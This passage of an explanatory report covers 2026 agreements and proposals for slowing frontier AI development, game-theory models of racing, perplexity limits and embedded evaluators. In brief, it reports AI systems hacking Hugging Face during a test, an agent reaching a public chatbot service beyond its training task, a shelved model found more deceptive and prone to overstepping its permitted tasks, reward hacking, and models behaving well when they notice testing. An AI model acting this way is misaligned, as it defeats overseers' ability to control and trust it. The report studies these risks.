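| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access, who also report incidents | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to establish them |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | None |
| Governments require other developers to admit evaluators | Possible laws or regulations at some later time |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | None |

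Under the Accord, companies are to prevent unintended hacking, the kind of failure that occurred at Hugging Face. The Accord does not address Amodei's other concern, that models could speed up their own development, because a company with good controls could allow this without limit and still comply. The four layers resemble the later version of Responsible Care, in which outside auditors certified how chemical companies managed their risks but not how much they polluted.

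The Accord came seventeen days after Amodei's essay. The Moncloa economic agreement was also signed seventeen days after the Spanish government's draft programme, but the Spanish parties had a more detailed draft to work from and were trading concessions. At the White House, no company gave up anything in return for a rival's restraint, and the government promised nothing specific in return for the companies' signatures. The Accord needed the consent of six competing companies and a president who opposed slowing down, so it was unlikely to limit the pace of AI development.

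People disagreed about how much the agreement achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei, a signatory, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks, who had not signed, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's view was close to the administration's position that companies should police themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

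The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* found that the four layers went little further than frontier developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently offered evaluators employee-like access, a stricter commitment than anything in the Accord. The Center thought the regular meetings might matter more, especially if the president's signature gave rivals some protection under competition law when they discussed safety. The Accord may also have made outside evaluation more acceptable in Washington, where officials had distrusted the groups best qualified to do it and Sacks had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience".

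### What each company did alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in ways the Accord did not require. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Its rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026), so customers waited about a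 month longer for a new model.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei said the delay had freed staff to work on security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. He promised to extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

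Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long.

Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 48 days, the interval between the releases of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, it could use its newest model for capabilities research during 34 of those 48 days. Under the 60-day wait that Amodei wants for everyone, the models used for that research would always be at least one behind the newest.

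When a company pauses because something has gone wrong, it may have had little choice, so its rivals learn less about whether it would hold back in calmer times. TechCrunch linked OpenAI's pause to a series of security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In one, an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. Amodei insisted that Anthropic's delay was not a response to any incident.

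Outsiders can see when a model is released, but not when its training starts or stops. The best evidence for Anthropic's delay is the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it the company said it had recently chosen to put off pretraining for more than a month. Tech Trenches was sceptical of the company's motives but accepted that it had probably delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to continue.

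The 14-day rule is harder still to confirm. A tool that speeds up experiments might help researchers both study alignment and build a stronger model, and Anthropic decides which kind of work it is. Evaluators inside the company could settle some of these questions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices under an agreement made in October. But Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators all the access that "employee-like" implied, partly because the companies had trade secrets to protect.

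### The Paris Call

Governments other than Washington's joined a separate agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

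The alerts could usefully add to the Accord, whose reports stay within each company. If one developer's agents find a new way to escape a test, its competitors would benefit from hearing about it before their own models do the same. But the signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and a company can avoid an outside test by deciding that the test isn't appropriate.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta had accepted the Accord six weeks earlier. Microsoft had stayed out of the Accord but joined the Paris Call, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Each agreement therefore leaves out a major competitor of the companies that joined it, and neither includes China.

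### The proposals of November

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the kind of limit that the Accord lacked. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published the company's figures. Developers would then agree on capability thresholds, measured levels of ability that they would not exceed until specified safeguards were in place.

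Pachocki expected the problem to get worse. AI might help produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, while models became more aware of when they were being tested. He thought AI would also speed up research on monitoring, but probably not enough to keep up. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he therefore argued that developers should stop at a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and should eventually agree on a series of further limits.

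One possible milestone was a successor to the tools that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. But the proposal did not settle on a milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the competing AI division at Microsoft, supported the proposal and gave a perplexity figure for one of Microsoft's models, as Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reported. Publishing such figures is a small concession, since they help rivals judge how far ahead a company is, but a rival can respond at once by publishing its own.

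Altman and Brockman developed the idea in a post on 30 November. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes the post as building on Pachocki's essay. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding, so there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models. They did not explain who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

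Amodei had published his second essay a few hours earlier. It outlined a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly they could use AI to improve AI, and would slow progress at the frontier more generally. His September plan had relied on companies to coordinate, with government support, but he now wanted the law to impose some of the limits directly.

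OpenAI's thresholds and Amodei's waiting periods would affect rivals differently. A threshold stops the leading developer first and lets the others continue until they reach the same level, so the leader may lose its advantage before anyone else has to stop. A waiting period applies to every frontier developer from the start, and hurts most the company that gains most from using its own models in research. A leader might therefore prefer waiting periods, and a company catching up might prefer thresholds, even if both were sincere about safety.

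By early December the commitments and proposals had very different standing.

| Standing | Measure | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed** | Four layers of control and regular meetings on standards | The six companies in the Accord |
| **Agreed** | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | The signatories of the Paris Call |
| **Offered alone** | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
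| **Offered alone** | A delay until at least January and a 14-day wait | Anthropic |
| **Urged** | Common capability thresholds | No group of developers |
| **Urged** | A 60-to-90-day wait, required by law | No government |

Nobody had yet agreed to the measures that would slow AI down most. Neither the Accord nor the Paris Call limited how fast a developer could race, and Anthropic could shorten its own waiting period without a rival's consent. The Accord does give its six signatories a place to negotiate a stricter pact. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman suggested using the Accord's promise to establish standards as the basis for a discussion of perplexity. Microsoft, the first competitor to offer its own figure, did not make that promise.

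## Would an AI developer gain by breaking a pact to slow down?

Respecting a capability threshold or a waiting period would slow a developer down, and the developer would do it only if cheating would leave it worse off. Researchers have built mathematical models of the AI race to compare the two outcomes.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one of the earliest models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

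Suppose skill varies between 0 and 2, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, both choose full caution and there is no risk. If each knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. It rises to 42 per cent if each also knows the other's, because teams that know they are close in skill take less care in order to get ahead. With five teams, the chances in these three cases are 60, 67 and 67 per cent. More teams and more information usually raise the risk in this model. But when skill matters much more than caution and teams know only their own skill, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

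Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain. This weakened the case for secrecy. In their model, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise openness helps, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. They cite the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

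*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the model, a cautious firm can still get its rivals to slow down if it can convincingly commit to going slowly.

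In all three models each competitor chooses only once, so nobody can respond to a rival that breaks its word.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second paper by the two economists, examines when firms that care only about profit would keep such an agreement without a government to enforce it.

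The model has two firms. Each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest it can go), can change it at any time, and can see how capable the other's AI is. Safety, meaning what researchers and institutions know about controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, which is the only harm the firms consider.

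Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, a year of racing raises a firm's profit by about 65 per cent and cuts its rival's by about 26 per cent. If both race for a year, each firm's profit rises by about 22 per cent. The firms discount future profits at a rate r. If r is 0.25, a profit one year away is worth about 78 per cent of the same profit today.

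A firm that follows the racing strategy always moves at speed 1. Under the pacing strategy, if the firms are level with each other and with safety, both move at speed g and run no risk. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses when, if ever, to wait. If the firms are level but have moved past safety, both pause until safety catches up, unless safety is so far behind that waiting is not worthwhile.

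### When cheating pays

Suppose the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant λ whenever a firm is past safety. For two firms that start level with safety, the value of pacing together for ever, as a multiple of current annual profit, is

1/(r − g(α − β)),

and the value of racing together is

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth both firms would get from racing instead of pacing. With the numbers above and a g of 0.5, profits grow by 0.2 a year if both race and 0.1 if both pace. Joint pacing is therefore better if the hazard is at least 0.10, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year. These numbers illustrate the argument and are not estimates for real companies.

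If the hazard is below 0.10, no pact to slow down can last. One firm racing creates as much risk as both racing, and a firm that races alone earns at least as much as it would if both raced. By racing, a firm can therefore guarantee itself the value of a joint race, which at this level of hazard is more than the pact offers.

A hazard above 0.10 makes both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but as in the prisoner's dilemma, that does not rule out cheating. If the rival kept pacing regardless, cheating would be worth

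1/(r − α + gβ + λ).

At a hazard of 0.15 this is 20, three times the 6.67 that the firm gets from keeping the pact.

The rival's response removes this gain. In the basic model, B immediately sees A speed up and can go just as fast, so A never builds a lead and gets only a joint race, which is worth 5. A can expect B to respond, because B would fall behind if it held back while A raced, and would be no safer.

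The hazard of racing and the rival's response both discourage a firm from breaking the pact, and their effects add together. A firm that races instead of pacing raises its profit growth by (1 − g)α, or 0.25 a year, but takes on the hazard λ. If its rival also races, the firm loses (1 − g)β, or 0.15, of that growth. It therefore keeps the pact if λ + 0.15 is at least 0.25. If λ is above 0.25, the firm would keep pacing even if its rival never responded.

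These two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, separate the three regions in the paper's main theorem. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone.

| Hazard a year | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival keeps pacing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10 | No upper limit | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 5 | 20 | Racing and pacing |
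| 0.30 | 6.67 | 2.86 | 5 | Only pacing |

The value in the top row has no upper limit because the cheating developer's profits grow faster than discounting and risk reduce them. If the risk rises as a developer goes further past the safe point, the theorem uses an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising risk.

In the middle region, the firms play something like an assurance game, so a pact can help just by changing what each expects the other to do. In the top region, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a small lead would rather slow down to the speed of safety while its rival catches up.

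Faster safety research makes a pact easier to keep, because firms that slow to its pace give up less growth. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall from 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.10.

A pact can also come too late. If a model's capabilities are already ahead of safety work, the model stays dangerous during a pause, and the firms bear that risk without gaining any extra growth. At a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms would accept a pause of up to about 15 months for safety to catch up, but would race if it needed longer.

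Firms may not choose the safest pact they could keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that in part of the middle region, which includes the example with a hazard of 0.15, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The public would bear the extra danger without sharing those profits.

The paper also puts an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, for firms that start level with safety. The limit applies when r is greater than α and g is greater than one half, a condition the example does not meet. A firm can always guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's wish to avoid disaster, so no equilibrium can be dangerous enough to push the firms' average payoff below that minimum. The limit therefore excludes only risks that the firms would refuse to protect their own profits.

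### Hidden models

Developers use new AI models internally before releasing them, so rivals detect their progress after a lag. In another version of the economic model, a firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, and a new AI model brings neither profit nor risk until its release. A cheat can then race for L before its rival responds, which builds a lead of (1 − g)L. With a lag of one year, the lead is half a year of racing. The rival can go no faster than the cheat, so it never catches up if both keep racing. In the example, a lead of that size makes the cheat's profits about 16 per cent higher than in a level race.

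In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. At a hazard of 0.15, cheating with a lag of L years is worth 20 − 15e^(−0.05L). This is 5 when there is no lag, and it exceeds the pact's value of 6.67 once the lag is longer than about 2.4 years.

| Hazard a year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 5 months |
| 0.12 | 11 months |
| 0.15 | 2.4 years |
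| 0.20 | 5.9 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

Some of these lags look easy to meet in an industry that releases new models every few months. But the real limits are probably shorter, because a hidden model can speed up its developer's research, which makes it doubtful that the developer gains nothing before release. The assumption that a hidden model is harmless is also doubtful, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. This risk favours the pact, because a developer that cheated would face it before earning any profit from the model.

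A developer may therefore gain by letting others see its unreleased models, if its rivals do the same. The paper suggests an embedded evaluator, such as METR, as one way to shorten the lag. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and developers slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can use them too.

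### More firms and a bigger prize

Gan's own model has three developers. Racing, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition to fit that racing speed. The model therefore cannot show how fast developers would really race, but it is useful for comparing remedies. (A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), deals with a pause between states.)

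A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Each additional developer also makes the others race harder, but this need not make a pact impossible. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh find a limit to how far two firms will go if each sees immediately when the other stops. They note that the same argument works for any number of firms, but with ten developers it is much harder for each to see what all the others are doing.

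The assumption that nobody wins outright probably matters most. In the two-firm model, the firm behind still earns a profit and can still retaliate. Fiercer competition alone helps the pact because it makes retaliation more painful. If β rose from 0.3 to 0.4, so that each firm's progress hurt the other more, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. A decisive lead hurts the pact by making retaliation useless, as in the repeated game. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory.

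Gan tried to measure how much the prize for arriving first contributes to the danger. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent. The rest of the difference arises because each developer ignores the danger it creates for the others. The shares are averages over the two orders in which these causes can be removed, because the order affects the result.

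### Who bears the disaster

A company might survive a disaster that it caused. If each disaster only halved the firms' profits, a hazard of 0.15 would affect their decisions as much as a hazard of 0.075 does in the original model. Because 0.075 is below the lower cutoff, both firms would race, even though the danger to everyone else had not changed. If a disaster instead ruined only the careless firm, its rival could stay safe by being careful and might gain the ruined firm's customers, which would encourage caution even without a pact.

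Firms do not always hold back when a disaster would hurt them all equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and everyone suffers from a disaster. Firms in this model choose to race however large the disaster would be. A firm suffers just as much if its rival causes the disaster, so it has no reason to leave the prize to the rival. This is close to Dziuda's explanation of why firms join a race they expect to regret. The reasoning holds if the rival will go ahead anyway, but under the pacing strategy a firm that holds back can count on its rival to do the same.

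### Safety work and investors

In the two-firm model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If slowing down freed staff and computing power for safety work, as Amodei said Anthropic's delay had done, g might be 0.6 under a pact instead of 0.5, and the lower cutoff would fall from 0.10 to 0.08. But safety researchers may need more capable models to study, as Amodei argued about 2023. If a slowdown held back their work and g fell to 0.4, the cutoff would rise to 0.12.

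Gan points out that a slowdown can even add to the danger if nobody learns anything during it, because people spend longer living with systems that are already unsafe. But in Gan's model, safety work is also a poor substitute for a limit on speed. If every developer had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could still race, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent.

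The two-firm model also leaves out investors. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors in AI companies have bet on speed and so will not let the companies slow down. That may be too strong, since Anthropic's share price rose when its delay made the news, but a six-week delay is weak evidence. Pressure for quick returns would act like a higher r. With a constant hazard, this leaves both cutoffs unchanged but shortens the longest lag at which a pact can hold. At a hazard of 0.15, raising r from 0.25 to 0.35 reduces that lag from 2.4 years to 1.5. If the hazard grows as firms move further past safety, impatience also raises the level of danger needed to sustain pacing, because the worst risks lie furthest in the future.

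### When rivals disagree about the risk

Both firms in the model know how dangerous racing is. Suppose instead that A puts the hazard at 0.15 and B puts it at 0.05. B expects a payoff of 10 from a joint race and 6.67 from the pact, so it races. A cannot deter B by threatening to race, because B prefers a joint race to the pact. Once B is racing, A gains nothing by holding back, so it races too. A pact of this kind therefore lasts only if even its least worried member is worried enough to prefer it to a joint race.

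An outside penalty could keep B in the pact, but it would have to cost B more than 3.3 times its current annual profit. Alternatively, the firms could agree to slow down only if a test showed that models had become dangerous. B would give up little by signing, because it expects models to pass, and A would gain protection in the case it fears. If models failed, B would have a reason to raise its estimate of the risk. The firms would have to agree on the test beforehand, because otherwise B could dispute the result.

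Even people who consider AI very dangerous may work for companies that would profit more by racing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is a hazard of about 0.01 a year, a tenth of the lower cutoff in the example. At that hazard, a firm interested only in profit would pace only if racing together raised annual profit growth by no more than about one percentage point.

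The comparison is rough. Lesser disasters could also end a company's profits, for example if a government responded by shutting down the industry, and the risk during an all-out race could be well above the average for the decade. Still, the comparison suggests that a voluntary pact depends on leaders who care about more than profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

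A developer may not know how worried its rival is. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, which is how a rival that considers the danger imaginary would behave. If the firms have little trust in each other's willingness to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, they may either stop together or race for ever. If it is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race for ever.

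Rival firms may need little trust in each other if the danger is extreme. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing brings disaster after one period on average, and a firm takes two periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped. The firms can then agree to stop together if each thinks there is at least a 9 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop.

Faster detection can make such an agreement harder to reach, because a firm that can quickly confirm whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep racing until it has done so. If there is about an 8 per cent chance that the rival is willing to stop, stopping together works when detection takes 3 periods on average but fails when it takes 1. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about 0.6 periods.

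## How could rivals check that a pact is being kept?

A pact to slow AI down could limit a model's capabilities, limit the speed and computing power of its training, or require particular safeguards. Each promise needs its own kind of check. Testing a model shows roughly what it can do, but not when its training began. Electricity records may reveal a large training run, but they can't show whether anyone is reading the safety alerts. Even an inspector who monitors those alerts full-time may not learn of a second model in another building.

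### Perplexity as a yardstick

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To calculate perplexity, a tester runs a model on text that was not in its training data and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the probabilities for a three-token text were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average, 1.39, is called the log-perplexity or loss. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, here 4, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

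OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token therefore rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 per cent for Astra.

Jakub Pachocki argues for using loss in a pact because it stays meaningful as other tests become outdated. The benchmarks used for GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4. New abilities have also tended to appear as loss falls. OpenAI began getting groundbreaking mathematics from a model at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and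 is rewarded for good results. A pact that set a minimum loss could therefore stop a model before anyone has found out what it can do.

Such a limit might soon apply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about 17 months at the old rate and about two and a half months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced some of this acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

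Pachocki also listed several weaknesses. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and near that minimum a small drop may represent a large gain in ability. Reasoning at length before answering can also make a model far more capable without changing its loss, so perplexity misses that gain.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they test on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, so that each needs 50 bits to reproduce it. If one model splits the passage into 25 tokens, it needs 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4. If the other splits it into 20 longer tokens, it needs 2.5 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 5.7. Both need half a bit per byte, which is why Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested reporting bits per byte instead. Microsoft could compare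 its own model, which scored 0.819, directly with OpenAI's only because it used the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

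First, it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **OpenAI o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **OpenAI o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **OpenAI GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.279 | 130 |
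| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| **Anthropic internal model, November 2026** | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies use different data and units, so losses can be compared only within each company. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss shows roughly the least a model can do, but not the most.

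Kaplan also thinks a loss limit would be easy to game. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one. They could change how training winds down, or train the model partly on a different objective, to make the loss look worse while the finished product worked just as well. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so developers would give up almost nothing by doing this. By contrast, to lower its score on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

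The last objection is that developers would respond to the limit by putting a smaller base model through much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to score points instead of doing the task. In the company's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, four of its models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from smallest to largest. This is thin evidence that a stronger base is safer, because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Kaplan concedes that models with stronger bases can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

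The objection about reinforcement learning is the strongest, and Pachocki had already accepted it. He had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two companies are closer than they appear in the exchange. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. But a capability index describes a model that already exists, so the developer may discover only afterwards that it has passed the limit. Anthropic's comparison was also not quite fair, since 凤凰网 notes that Claude models ran in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one.

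A score also describes only the model the developer chooses to test. In September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8, higher than Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Rivals who watched only its public releases would have been about two months behind, and such hidden progress makes cheating more attractive.

### Evaluators inside the company

Checking safeguards requires people who can see them at work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei describing embedded evaluators, who would check a company's everyday practices in detail, including how it trains its models. For example, if a company promised to monitor all its internal agents, an evaluator could set up a harmless agent that misbehaves and see whether anyone noticed.

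Similarly, federal examiners work full-time inside the largest American banks, where the law entitles them to see records and question staff. They keep most of what they learn confidential, and their agencies can order a bank to change its conduct. An embedded evaluator has no such powers and sees only what the company agrees to show. Even with their legal powers, about 65 bank examiners from one agency working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 failed to see the danger in trades that lost the bank more than $6 billion.

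OpenAI tried a small version of embedded evaluation between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses they found in its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

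Altman then promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it would send six people for four months to look for signs that models were subverting their developers' controls. METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce would look for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire would study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

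This was much less than an employee would see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI had not approved in advance contacted Apollo, Apollo had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

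Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

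In October, Anthropic gave METR what METR called high access so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Unlike in OpenAI's summer pilot, METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them.

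A rival that has agreed to a limit needs to know whether the other side has exceeded it. If it trusts the evaluator, the evaluator's verdict may be enough, without the evidence behind it. METR now works inside both companies, so it could apply the same standard to each. But neither arrangement covers the whole company, so a breach could occur in a part the evaluators have no right to see. The arrangements also don't commit either company to admit evaluators indefinitely.

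### Counting chips and computing power

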